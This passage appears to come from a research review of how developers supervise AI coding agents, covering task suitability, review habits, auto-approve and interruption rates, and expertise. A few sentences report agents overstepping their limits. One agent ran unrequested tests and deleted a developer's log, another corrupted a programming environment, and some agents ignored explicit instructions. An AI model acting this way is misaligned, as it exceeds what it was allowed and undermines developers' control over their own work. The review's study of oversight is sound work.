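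| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small or straightforward tasks | 33 | 1 | Maybe suitable |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 | Maybe suitable |
| Tedious or repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 | Maybe suitable |
| Documentation | 20 | 0 | Maybe suitable |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 | Maybe suitable |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 | Controversial |
| High-level planning | 13 | 23 | Controversial |
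| Finished code at the first attempt, with no checks or changes | 5 | 23 | Maybe unsuitable |
| Fitting into existing or legacy code | 3 | 17 | Maybe unsuitable |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 | Maybe unsuitable |
| Business logic or work needing domain knowledge | 2 | 15 | Maybe unsuitable |
| Replacing human expertise or decisions | 0 | 12 | Maybe unsuitable |
| High-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks | 0 | 8 | Maybe unsuitable |

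The counts come from open questions, so a respondent who didn't mention documentation may still hand it to an agent every day. Even the most common entry came from only about a third of respondents. Still, the order broadly matches the autonomy ratings in the survey by Wu and colleagues.

Developers disagreed about using agents for planning, partly because they meant different things by it. Many of those in favour wanted an agent they could argue with, and one observed developer asked the agent to challenge his proposals. Most of those against were thinking of handing the planning over to the agent, and one of them warned that an agent's architectural decisions could "come to bite back".

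Size alone doesn't seem to make a task unsuitable for agents. Seven respondents said agents were bad at big tasks, and one disagreed. But one of the observed developers had used agents to move a project to React, a library for building user interfaces, in three days instead of an estimated two weeks. Huang and colleagues suspect this worked because React is common and the existing code gave the agent a pattern to follow.

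### Supervision as a loop

Long before coding agents, engineers studied how people oversee machines that do most of the work. Thomas Sheridan's theory of "human supervisory control", developed for systems such as autopilots and industrial robots, has five stages. A pilot, for example, chooses a route and altitude (plan), enters them into the autopilot (teach), watches the instruments (monitor), and changes the settings or takes over when necessary (intervene). After the flight, she uses the experience to plan the next one better (learn). Some stages repeat, as when the pilot returns to teaching by changing the settings.

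*The Work Behind Delegation* adapts this theory to coding agents. Its researchers observed 19 developers with three to 26 years of experience, recruited through university forums, developer communities in South Korea, LinkedIn and international networks. Each participant spent up to 40 minutes on a task from one of their own projects, using their normal setup, and then drew a diagram of how they supervise agents, marking the stages and the points where they go back. The researchers built a first version of the framework after eight sessions and revised it while comparing it with the remaining 11. The final version has seven stages: Plan, Monitor, Wait, Review, Teach, Manual Fix and Update Assets.

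A backend developer who was building a prototype of a web game with Codex illustrates the first stages. The developer's plan was detailed enough for the agent to act on directly, so "the planning itself was the teaching". Unlike an autopilot, which needs a separate set of commands, a coding agent can work from the same text the developer used to plan the task.

While the agent ran, the developer alternated between reading its output, which the framework calls Monitor, and doing something else, which it calls Wait. If the output looked badly wrong, the developer stopped the agent, which leads back to the Plan state.

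Another participant, who was adding diagrams to a maths generator, described reviewing a finished run by counting how many tests passed and then trying the feature by hand. Developers who find a problem during review can explain it to the agent (Teach) or correct the code themselves (Manual Fix), and then review again. One participant said most of his follow-up prompts added something he had forgotten to mention. Another made a change by hand because it was quicker.

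In Update Assets, which is optional, the developer writes down what she learned from the job in files that the agent will read next time. After the rate-limit job, she might add a line to the project's instructions saying that request counts belong in the shared database. Sheridan's supervisor learns from experience, but here the developer also puts some of what she learns into the agent's instructions.

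The researchers showed participants Sheridan's stages before asking them to draw, which probably made their diagrams look more like his. The differences are therefore more convincing than the similarities. Participants separated reviewing from monitoring, although Sheridan treats them as one stage, and they added waiting, which his scheme doesn't include. One participant said he spends the waiting time on other work or on YouTube.

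### What developers discuss online

The researchers then applied the framework to Reddit discussions from May to August 2026. They chose 102 threads with many descriptions of supervision, which had 12,912 comments in total. In the first 30 threads they marked 1,114 relevant passages. About 33% concerned reviewing, 21% updating assets, 18% planning, 7% monitoring and 4% fixing code by hand.

These shares measure what people write about, not how they spend their time. Developers may write often about reviewing because it is hard, and rarely about waiting because there is little to say about it. Still, these developers wrote far more about plans, results and reusable instructions than about watching an agent work.

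Some developers had handed part of the supervision to software. In one setup, a second agent reviews the first agent's code and sends it back until the review finds no more problems. Another developer uses a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a set point, to run the most relevant test after every edit. This alerts the agent that it has broken something before it builds on the mistake. One developer said the advantage of hooks is that they run every time, whereas an agent can gradually stop following a written instruction.

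These developers still keep control, by deciding in advance what should be checked and when a person should step in. This works only for problems they anticipated. A second agent may catch others, but it can also miss the same problems as the first, so one developer had models from different companies check each other.

### Who watches the agent

Two other studies have findings that seem to conflict on whether developers watch their agents work. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (2025), in *Sharp Tools*, asked 19 Microsoft developers to use Cursor on 33 open issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, in projects they had contributed to. Participants followed the agent live after 84% of their prompts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, and found that they rarely monitored agents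 in real time.

| Study | Participants | Watching live | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, early 2025 | 19, most of them new to agents | After 84% of prompts | Read the diff after 67% of responses that changed code |
| Dhanorkar and colleagues, July–August 2025 | 17 regular users | Rare, usually a quick look | The form of oversight they discussed most |
| Huang and colleagues, August–October 2025 | 13 with agent experience | Close, in unfamiliar code | 9 reviewed every change |
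| *The Work Behind Delegation*, 2026 | 19 regular users | Alternated with other activities | A separate stage, often with several checks |

Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that their participants didn't need to watch their agents because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly. That can't be the whole explanation, since the runs Kumar and colleagues observed were also short. Kumar's participants stopped the agent in 39% of responses with more than three actions, such as code changes or terminal commands, in 9% of the others, and in 11% overall, which means that only about one in 15 responses had more than three actions.

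The setting is a better explanation. Kumar and colleagues' participants were trying an unfamiliar tool while thinking aloud, usually by controlling the researcher's computer remotely. They had about an hour and little else to do. Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants were describing ordinary working days, when they had other things to do. The 84% probably reflects a first hour with an agent more than habits after several months.

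Kumar and colleagues also provide some evidence that keeping control helps developers solve issues. Participants who split an issue into parts and delegated one at a time solved 83% of their issues, while those who gave the agent the whole issue at once solved 38%. Participants also solved a larger share of issues when they wrote some of the code themselves (11 of 14, compared with 5 of 15).

These gaps are large, but the participants chose how to work, and those who split their issues also read the existing code more often, so they may have been more thorough in general. "Solved" means the participant was satisfied with the code, not that the project accepted it. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models can handle whole issues far more reliably, which would weaken the case for splitting up simple ones.

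### Shortcuts in reviewing

Dhanorkar and colleagues found that reviewing the result often meant something less than reading all the code. Their participants relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed summaries, file lists or function names for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

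The first shortcut is risky because agents often break explicit instructions, as Tang and colleagues found. Several participants recognised that how safe the second is depends on who wrote the tests and whether anyone read them. One participant thought that nobody would need to look at the source code if people took full responsibility for the tests.

Developers find it hard to avoid reviewing code they aren't qualified to judge. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. "I reviewed every line and they looked legit," he said, but he admitted that he couldn't judge Go code well. In a log, this would look like a careful review. Some participants gave the same prompt to two different agents and trusted the answer more if both agreed, which helps only to the extent that the agents make different mistakes.

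Participants read code most closely when more depended on it. One working on a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how it worked. Another, who often built prototypes for demonstrations, was happy with "letting the agent just run wild".

Developers are tempted to take shortcuts because reviewing an agent's work takes a lot of effort. They found the agent's code harder to understand than their own, and after each correction they felt they had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something else. In Wu and colleagues' survey, most developers said agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising agents mentally demanding.

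### Do professionals really "control"?

Huang and colleagues define control fairly broadly. They count the three developers working in unfamiliar code as controlling their agents, although those three didn't necessarily read what the agents wrote. Under this definition, hardly anyone who pays attention during a session could count as vibing. If control means reviewing every change, nine of the 13 developers (69%) qualify. Even if the 13 had been a random sample, the share among all professionals could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 87%.

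The observed developers weren't a random sample. Twelve came through the researchers' networks, and all had to have a task they could show to outsiders. For the survey, Huang and colleagues emailed 4,141 people who had been active around AI-related projects on GitHub, and 6% responded. They wanted AI enthusiasts, because such people would know what agents can do. One might expect enthusiasts to give agents more freedom than other developers, so their caution supports the claim that professionals keep control. But people who answer a detailed survey about their methods may be unusually methodical.

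*The Work Behind Delegation* can't show how common control is either, because its researchers picked people who were likely to have supervisory habits of their own. That choice suits a study of how supervision works, but it fills the sample with people who supervise.

Developers probably supervised their agents more closely than usual because they were being observed. Few people would accept code unread while a researcher watches and asks about their workflow. Also, a developer who normally gives an agent an hour-long job can't do that in a 45-minute session, so she will probably bring a smaller task and check it more often.

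The survey avoids the second problem and reduces the first. About half of its respondents mentioned directing the architecture and design, and on average respondents felt they had to change the agent's code about half the time. One said he would "never let the agent be completely autonomous", but another said a prototype of about 2,000 lines could be vibe coded efficiently. The second comment matches what Dhanorkar and colleagues heard, and it means "professionals don't vibe" holds better for production software than for professionals' work in general.

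The most serious limitation is that most of the observed developers used models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, that newer ones have long since surpassed. One survey respondent had already noticed that tasks no longer had to be as small as they did a few months earlier. Huang and colleagues expect better agents to reduce the need for line-by-line review, but they think production software will still need human supervision and clear instructions.

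That seems right for decisions that depend on what a company or its customers want, because developers will still have to tell a better model what that is. The short steps are less likely to last, because developers used them partly to avoid agent mistakes that were hard to untangle later, and that reason weakens as agents improve. One developer in the 2026 Reddit discussions already has agents that run for days without interruption.

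Developers say they want something between approving every action and approving none. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven preferred the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted to hear from it only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their most common worries were subtle bugs that get through review (13 of 21) and losing their own understanding of the code (12 of 21), and approving individual commands does little to prevent either.

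### Control without approving each action

Professionals can keep control in this sense while approving most actions automatically, because they plan the work and review the code. Suppose a developer divides the rate-limit job into four steps. She decides in her plan that the limit applies to each account and that the count goes in the shared database. She then runs the agent in auto mode and reads the diff after each step. If each step takes ten actions, the agent takes 40 actions without her approval, but she has made the main decisions and read all the code. A survey of permission settings would count her among the least cautious users, although Huang and colleagues would say she was in control.

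One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants read the plan, objected to anything he didn't like, and looked at the agent's work at the end. "I don't care what it does in between," he said. Anthropic's figures fit this pattern, since users reject plans far more often than permission requests.

The studies don't show whether developers made this trade deliberately. Huang and colleagues didn't ask their 99 survey respondents about permission settings, so nobody knows how many approved actions automatically. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants used the default agent mode and hadn't looked much into the configuration.

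Even when developers control the plan and review the result, an agent can do damage in between. In Kumar and colleagues' study, an agent ran tests nobody had asked for and deleted the log that the developer was reading. Another agent ran a long series of terminal commands that corrupted the programming environment, and the developer had to abandon the issue. Watching the agent didn't always help. One participant saw that the agent was on the wrong path but let it finish, saying "I am scared it will break something".

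A developer who no longer approves each action needs another way to limit what the agent can do. One of Dhanorkar and colleagues' participants kept a list of things the agent must never delete, and another experimented in a sandbox. In Wu and colleagues' survey, though, more autonomy wasn't associated with more safeguards. Many professionals may therefore have good control over what their agents build but much less over what the agents do while building it.

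## How habits change with experience

Most professionals in the observation studies had already formed their habits, and researchers watched each of them only once. To see how habits develop, researchers have to compare people with different amounts of experience. Experience can mean tenure with the tool, expertise at the task, or professional experience (years worked as a developer).

A developer with a 20-year career who has just installed Claude Code has no tenure with it, and if her first question is about Rust, a programming language she has never used, she is also a novice at the task. Anthropic gives the opposite example of an accountant who has never used Python but is an expert at the task because they can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce.

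### Auto-approve and interruptions by tenure

In its February study, Anthropic counted tenure in sessions. Users with more sessions approved actions automatically more often, but they also interrupted more often.

| | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions on full auto-approve | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

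The interruption rate nearly doubled as users gained experience but stayed low. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption.

Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how people supervise. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong, and they may also have learned when to step in. Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight. It expects the interruption rate to level off. The curve may already be flattening, but too few users have very high session counts to be sure.

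In the rate-limit job, a new user in Manual mode sees a prompt before the agent edits the login system, and she refuses. An experienced user on auto-approve gets no prompt, so he has to notice the edit and press a key to stop it. Both object to the same action, but only his objection clearly counts as an interruption. It is unclear from Anthropic's main text whether a refused prompt also counts. If refusals aren't counted, experienced users might object no more often than new users do.

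The change in approval settings probably can't explain the whole increase in interruptions. Suppose auto-approved sessions rise from 20% to 40% of all sessions and have as many turns as the others. For that change alone to raise the interruption rate from 5% to 9%, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns in auto-approved sessions and only 1% in the rest. A difference that large is possible but seems unlikely.

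The averages also don't show that the same people both auto-approve sessions and interrupt the agent. Suppose experienced users never interrupt their auto-approved sessions, which make up 40% of the total, but interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60%. The overall rate would still be 9%. Anthropic could show whether this is happening by publishing separate interruption rates for auto-approved and manual sessions.

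### Settings, fatigue and harder tasks

One of two other explanations that Anthropic itself mentions is that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to choose the setting they preferred. The default has since changed for many users.

The gradual rise in auto-approve, which Anthropic sees as a sign that trust builds steadily, could also come from developers who each change their habits once. Suppose 20 of 100 developers use auto-approve from the start, and another 20 switch it on and leave it on, each at a different point between their 50th and 750th sessions. The share using it would rise gradually from 20% to 40%.

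A developer who has approved several thousand permission prompts may also turn on auto-approve because she is tired of them, even if she trusts the agent no more than before.

Anthropic's other explanation is that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. This probably accounts for part of the rise in interruptions. But according to the second-hand figures from Cosmic, users interrupted only 7.1% of turns on the most complex tasks. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, which is more than difficulty alone would explain even if they did only the most complex work. The comparison is rough, because the two figures come from different samples and experienced users may have the hardest tasks within the top category.

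### Heavy users who differed from the start

Anthropic's February study doesn't list another possibility, that the users who reach 750 sessions were different from the beginning. Suppose there are two types of developer, and neither ever changes. Cautious developers auto-approve 10% of their sessions, and hands-off developers auto-approve 50%. If 75% of newcomers are cautious and 25% are hands-off, the average is:

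0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%

If the mix is reversed among users with 750 sessions, the average is:

0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 50% = 40%

The average has doubled, although no one has changed their habits. The same change in the mix of developers can also explain the rise in interruptions. If cautious developers interrupt 3% of turns and hands-off developers interrupt 11%, the average rises from 5% to 9%.

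For the mix to reverse, hands-off newcomers would have to be nine times as likely as cautious ones to reach 750 sessions. For example, out of 1,000 newcomers, 75 of the 250 hands-off developers and 25 of the 750 cautious ones might reach that point. If hands-off developers were only three times as likely to reach it, the mix would become 50:50 and the average would rise to 30%, which is half the increase Anthropic found.

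Some effect of this kind is likely, because users had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who run several agents at once would reach that number sooner, and they also have more reason to switch off prompts. Cursor reports that the top 10% of its users consume nearly two-thirds of all tokens, or about 17 times as many per person as the other 90%. Wu and colleagues found that the autonomy developers reported giving their agents depended much more on the developer than on the activity, so it is plausible that there are stable types of developer.

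### What following the same people would show

Anthropic can link a user's Claude Code sessions, so it could take everyone who reached 750 sessions and look at their first 50. If they auto-approved only about 20% of those early sessions, their habits changed with experience. If they were already at 40%, the rise comes entirely from the mix of users. At 30%, each explanation would account for about half of the rise.

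Following the same people would still not prove that experience caused the change, because the agent also improves over time. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, in the middle of the period studied. A user who auto-approved more in January than in October may have gained confidence through practice, or she may have been using a better model. To separate the two, Anthropic could compare people who reached their 100th session in different months, since they would have the same amount of experience but be using different models.

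*Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a later study of developers using Cursor at 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Its conclusion was that better AI leads to greater demand for AI. But developers who used Cursor throughout that period also gained eight months of practice, which may explain some of the increased demand.

Outside researchers could run part of this test on SWE-chat's public logs, though not all of its 589 users will have used an agent long enough to show a trend.

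### How Anthropic's staff describe trust

Anthropic's data on its own staff track the workforce over time, but not individual employees. Between August and December 2025, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

An earlier study, *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, goes back further. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. It also analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts from February and August:

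| Average per transcript | February 2025 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest chain of tool calls without human input | 9.8 | 21.2 |
| Human turns | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| Task complexity, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 |

Staff gave Claude harder tasks and sent fewer prompts. The tool-call figures come from the longest chain in each transcript, so a typical chain would be shorter.

The fall in human turns and the later fall in interventions can't be combined into one trend. In August 2025, Anthropic's staff averaged 4.1 human turns per transcript but 5.4 interventions per session. Either interventions can include actions other than prompts, or the two figures come from different samples.

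In the interviews, many employees said they had started with simple tasks and gradually delegated more complex ones. One of them compared this to learning to rely on Google Maps, which he used at first only for routes he didn't know, then for routes where he was unsure of the last mile, and now even for his daily commute. He began by asking Claude for code in SQL, a database language he didn't know, but not in Python, which he knew. He now uses Claude Code as routinely as Google Maps.

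This engineer started with the work he was least able to check. Some colleagues instead kept Claude to familiar areas, where they could verify its output. A security engineer illustrated the danger of unfamiliar work with a solution from Claude that was "really smart in the dangerous way". It was something a talented junior engineer might propose, and only someone with experience would have seen the problem.

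Employees delegated work that was easy to verify, self-contained, low-stakes or boring. They generally kept high-level design for themselves, though many said that this boundary moved as models improved. The usage data partly support this, since design and planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9% of Claude Code tasks in six months, though that share is still small.

Employees kept checking Claude's work as they used it more. They estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. That range may group people who could delegate nothing with people who could delegate a fifth of their work. It is the lowest answer to a question in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* about full delegation a year ahead, and the question about current work may have used the same ranges. Employees may also have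 differed on whether "fully" allows a quick check.

Experience with an agent could also make people worse supervisors. Some employees worried that their coding skills would fade as they delegated more, and they need those skills to spot Claude's mistakes. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". A few solve some problems without Claude to maintain their skills. One senior engineer said he mostly used AI where he already knew what the answer should look like, an ability he had developed by programming without it. A developer who starts with an agent may have to deliberately develop the same judgement.

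The interviews are some of the best evidence that individuals change their habits, because people described how their own habits had changed. But they were relying on memory and talking to their employer about its own product, and the survey responses weren't anonymous. About half of the respondents had answered a general call on internal message channels, and the interviewees were the first 53 to respond, so enthusiasts and critics are probably overrepresented.

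### Fewer interventions, more interruptions

Staff interventions fell in late 2025, while more experienced customers interrupted more often than newer ones. These findings are compatible because they use different units and comparisons.

The staff figure counts interventions per session, and the customer figure is the share of turns interrupted, so the first can fall while the second rises. Anthropic's main text doesn't define an intervention, but it may include every follow-up prompt and every interruption. In that case, a six-turn session in which the user interrupts 5% of turns would have five follow-up prompts and an average of 0.3 interruptions, for a total of 5.3 interventions. If the same user later interrupts 9% of turns in a four-turn session, there would be three follow-up prompts and an average of 0.36 interruptions, for a total of about 3.4 interventions.

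The staff data also compare one workforce in August and December, between which Claude improved, while the customer data compare people with different numbers of sessions. Suppose newcomers interrupt 10% of turns with an older model and experienced users interrupt 14%, and a better model lowers these rates to 5% and 9%. A developer who starts with the older model and is experienced by the time the better one arrives goes from 10% to 9%, so she interrupts less than she used to but more than newcomers using the same model.

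Because Anthropic's employees aren't typical users, a fall in their interventions is also weak evidence about what customers will do as they gain experience.

### Long-standing users of Claude

Anthropic's March 2026 Economic Index report compares people who signed up for Claude at least six months before the February sample with everyone else. The longer-standing users were more likely to refine work with Claude over several rounds and much less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction. They were also 7 percentage points more likely to be using Claude for work.

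This finding contradicted Anthropic's guess from the previous year that experienced users would automate more. It also seems to conflict with the rise in auto-approve on Claude Code, but the Index's types of collaboration don't depend on permission settings, and the Index covers many people who don't write code.

The share of conversations that Anthropic's classifier labeled successful was also about 5 percentage points higher for long-standing users than for other users. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, and about 4 points when it also controlled for the model, type of use and country.

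Anthropic says this could mean that people get better at using AI with practice. It also acknowledges that early adopters may be more technical, and that people who got poor results may have left before the sample was taken. Comparing users on the same task doesn't remove the effect of people leaving. Suppose half of all newcomers succeed 60% of the time and half succeed 80% of the time, for an average of 70%. If 60% of the less successful group quit within six months but only 20% of the more successful group do, the average among those who remain rises to 73.3%. This would produce a gap of about the size Anthropic found without anyone improving.

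### More work per prompt for experts

Task expertise can be high or low regardless of how many sessions someone has had. In its June study of Claude Code, Anthropic used a classifier to rate task expertise on five levels, from novice to expert. The ratings depended on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them.

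Each prompt set off about five actions and 600 words of output in a typical novice session, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words in a typical expert session. Experts may bring different work, so Anthropic adjusted for the kind and value of the task, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. After these adjustments, each step up the expertise scale was associated with about 9% more actions and 13% more output.

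After adjustment, experts' prompts set off about 41% more actions than novices' prompts (1.09⁴, for the four steps from novice to expert). Without adjustment, the difference is 140%.

| Per prompt | Novice | Expert, as observed | Expert, at the adjusted rate per level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5 | 12 | About 7 |
| Words of output | 600 | 3,200 | About 980 |

Most of the observed gap therefore seems to come from differences in the work, the date, the user's occupation and the model. The last column assumes that each step from novice to expert has the same effect. If the first step has a much larger effect than the others, the adjusted gap between novices and experts could be wider than the table shows.

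The remaining difference may come from experts' clearer requests. A developer who asks for a limit on requests per account, names the shared database and says how to test several servers gives the agent enough detail to work for a long time. If she writes only "stop people overloading the site", the agent may make a small change or ask a question.

Part of the relationship between expertise and action count may also come from how Anthropic measures expertise. The classifier takes into account what users ask Claude to verify, so a request to run three sets of tests can raise both the expertise rating and the number of actions the agent takes. A high action count doesn't show how closely the user supervised the work.

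Experts also got better results than novices. After similar adjustments, 15% of novices' sessions reached verified success, which requires hard evidence such as a passing test, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Novices were also more likely to abandon sessions that ran into trouble. A developer who knows the subject reasonably well therefore seems to get most of the benefit, with deep mastery adding only a little.

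The June study can't show how people gain this expertise, because it has fewer than two sessions per person on average. A developer might move from novice to intermediate after a month of working with an agent, or she might let the agent handle the subject and remain a novice.

### Years as a developer

*The productivity impact of coding agents* (Schulz, 2025), a post on Cursor's own blog, summarises a study by Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago. Sarkar studied professional experience and how often Cursor users accepted the agent's edits. *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, by Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports the same figures and says the usage data covered 86,665 developers.

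More experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often. Each additional 6.6 years of work experience (one standard deviation) was associated with an acceptance rate about 6% higher relative to the average. If the average developer accepted half of the agent's edits, someone with 6.6 more years of experience would accept about 53%. The difference is small, but it remained after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority.

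Code completion showed the opposite pattern, with junior developers more likely to accept its suggestions. This may be because completion helps people who are already typing code, while using an agent requires describing the whole task, which experienced developers are probably better at. For each additional 6.6 years of experience, developers were 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask for a plan before any code. Users who planned first accepted more of the agent's code overall.

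Schulz had expected less experienced developers to accept more. He suggests that experienced developers may be better at managing the agent, more confident in judging its code, or working on better-defined tasks. If experienced developers get better code because they give better instructions, they can accept more without checking less, but if they are just more confident, they may also accept more mistakes.

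A high acceptance rate can mean that the agent's code is good or that its reviewers are lenient. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership reports that designers accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, though few designers are better than engineers at judging code. The designers may have asked for simpler things or accepted code they couldn't evaluate.

The study also compared 24 organisations that already used Cursor with eight that didn't. After the agent became Cursor's default, the 24 organisations merged 39% more code changes than expected from the trend in the other eight. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't change significantly over the next six months, which is some reassurance about quality. But the comparison is small and doesn't separate experienced developers from junior ones. Researchers could test whether experienced developers are right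 to accept more by checking how often each group's accepted code later had to be fixed.

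## Startups, enterprises, hobbyists and non-programmers

Usage logs rarely record what kind of organization a user works for or whether the user can program, so researchers usually have to infer both from the user's work. In April 2025, Anthropic had its analysis tool classify each coding conversation by the type of project it best fit, such as a personal project or work for a startup. Anthropic called the results educated guesses based on incomplete information.

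In its June 2026 study of Claude Code, Anthropic inferred the user's occupation instead. A classifier looked at file names, the user's vocabulary, the project context the agent loads at the start of a session, and any documents the user mentioned, such as legal filings or clinical data. Anthropic instructed it not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who writes a script to find missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. Anthropic could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions.

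This method can misidentify a person's job when the work is about another field. A professional programmer who builds the same script for a law firm would load the same contracts, so the classifier might label her a lawyer.

### What misclassification does to a comparison

Suppose software developers succeed in 40% of their sessions and everyone else in 30%. If a fifth of the sessions under each label really belong to the other group, the measured rates are:

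0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 30% = 38% for developers

0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 32% for everyone else

The true gap is ten percentage points, but the measured gap is six. In general, if a share *a* of one labelled group and a share *b* of the other are mislabelled, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*). Random labelling errors therefore make groups look more alike than they are.

Errors that depend on skill can have the opposite effect. If the classifier labels everyone who writes a precise technical prompt as a software professional, it moves the most capable amateurs into the software group, and the remaining amateurs look less capable than amateurs as a whole.

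Surveys can ask people their occupation, and the answers can differ greatly from the occupations inferred from usage data. In the June edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that 23% of survey respondents worked in management, while management accounted for only 4% of sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that managers use Claude for tasks other than management. A classifier that uses only the task would label a manager who asks for a script as a programmer. Another possible explanation is that managers were more willing to answer the survey.

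### Startups and enterprises

The summary of Anthropic's April 2025 analysis puts startup work at 33% of Claude Code conversations and enterprise work at 13%. The body of the report gives 32.9% for startups but 23.8% for enterprises.

The summary's 13% figure for the enterprise share on Claude Code is probably an error. According to the body, the startup share was nearly 20 percentage points higher on Claude Code than on the chat service Claude.ai, which puts the startup share on Claude.ai at about 13%. Someone may have copied that number into the summary by mistake.

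| Type of project | Claude Code | Claude.ai, coding only |
|---|---|---|
| Startup | 32.9% | About 13% |
| Enterprise | 23.8% | 25.9% |
| Everything else | 43.3% | About 61% |

The last row averages about 52%, which fits Anthropic's statement that students, academics, learners and people with personal projects made up half of interactions across the two products. If the enterprise share on Claude Code were 13%, the average would be nearly 58%. The gap between startups and enterprises on Claude Code was therefore probably about nine points, less than half the gap the summary implies.

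Even 23.8% may be too low, because the sample left out Claude Code sessions that ran through other companies' cloud services, which large companies may well prefer. But the classifier could have mistaken a five-person company that sells software to banks for an enterprise, which would make the figure too high.

These shares count conversations, so they measure adoption rather than how much autonomy users gave the agent. Startups could account for a third of all conversations even if their developers approved every command by hand.

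None of the main 2026 sources compares how much autonomy developers give agents at startups, at enterprises and as hobbyists. Jellyfish Research has telemetry from client companies but doesn't split its results by company size. Wu and colleagues report that 43% of their respondents identified as industry developers or interns and 32% as freelance or independent developers, but they don't compare the two groups' habits. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sorts users by occupation, not employer.

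Startups might give agents more freedom because they have fewer people to review the work and less to lose from a broken product. A simple comparison of settings couldn't confirm this, since default permissions differ between subscription plans and administrators can set them for a whole organisation. A large company with few auto-approved sessions might have cautious developers or a strict administrator. A better comparison would look at small and large companies on the same plan that let developers choose their own settings.

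### Hobby projects and the longest turns

The longest Claude Code turns got shorter from mid-January. Anthropic suggested that one reason might be the influx of new users, and another might be that people had returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

The conjecture requires that people worked on more hobby projects over the holidays and that those projects produced more very long turns. The first part is plausible, because the June Index shows that personal use of Claude Code rises at weekends. Anthropic found that work on backend architecture, API debugging and data storage falls most then, while AI agent design, quantitative trading and gaming rise most. Holidays probably have a similar effect.

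There is no direct evidence for the second part. Suppose 3 in 1,000 hobby turns last longer than 45 minutes, compared with 0.5 in 1,000 work turns. If hobby projects supply 20% of all turns during the holidays, one turn in 1,000 lasts longer than 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile is 45 minutes. If their share then drops to 10%, only 0.75 turns in 1,000 last that long, and the percentile falls below 45 minutes. The explanation works in this example, but only because we assumed that hobby turns are six times as likely as work turns to run that long.

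Ordinary work can certainly produce long turns too, as Jellyfish Research's data from client companies show.

Holidays could have added to the peak in early January, but they can't account for the autumn rise. The longest turns had been growing steadily since late September, long before most people had time off.

If hobby projects produce longer turns, the 99.9th percentile should rise every Saturday and fall every Monday. Anthropic's chart can't show this because it uses a seven-day average, which smooths out any weekly cycle. Daily figures would show the pattern if it exists. They would also help separate the holiday explanation from user growth, which wouldn't by itself produce a weekly cycle. The holiday conjecture is reasonable, but it will remain untested until someone publishes those figures.

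### Success outside software jobs

People in other occupations now get results from Claude Code that are close to those of software professionals, at least by Anthropic's measures:

| Outcome | Software occupations | Other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 30% | 26% |
| Verified success, sessions that produce code | 34% | 29% |
| At least partial success, sessions that produce code | 89% | 88% |

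In sessions that produced code, each of the ten largest occupational groups was within seven percentage points of the software group. Software and other occupations both improved over the seven months of the study, and the gap between them stayed about the same.

Managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above the software group. Anthropic suggests that skill at managing people may carry over to directing an agent. It also suspects that the measure may favor managers, because verified success can rest on the user's explicit confirmation, and managers may be more likely to confirm success when they get what they asked for.

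The same measure may disadvantage people who don't work like programmers. Commits and passing tests also count as evidence, and a lawyer with a folder of scripts may have neither. This could explain why the gap is five points for verified success but only one point for partial success, which doesn't require such evidence.

The true gap could be larger than the measured one if some sessions are misclassified. If 15% of the sessions under each label belong to the other group, a measured gap of five points means a true gap of about seven. The occupational comparison also doesn't appear to adjust for task difficulty. Building a page that totals survey responses for a marketing manager is easier than finding a fault in a payment system for an engineer, but both sessions could count as successes.

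People who work outside software may still know how to program. Scientists are among the largest groups, and many of them have written code for years. The figures therefore show that people in many jobs can get working code from an agent, but not how well complete non-programmers do. Understanding the task matters more than occupation in this study, where the gap between novices and everyone else is much wider than the gap between occupations.

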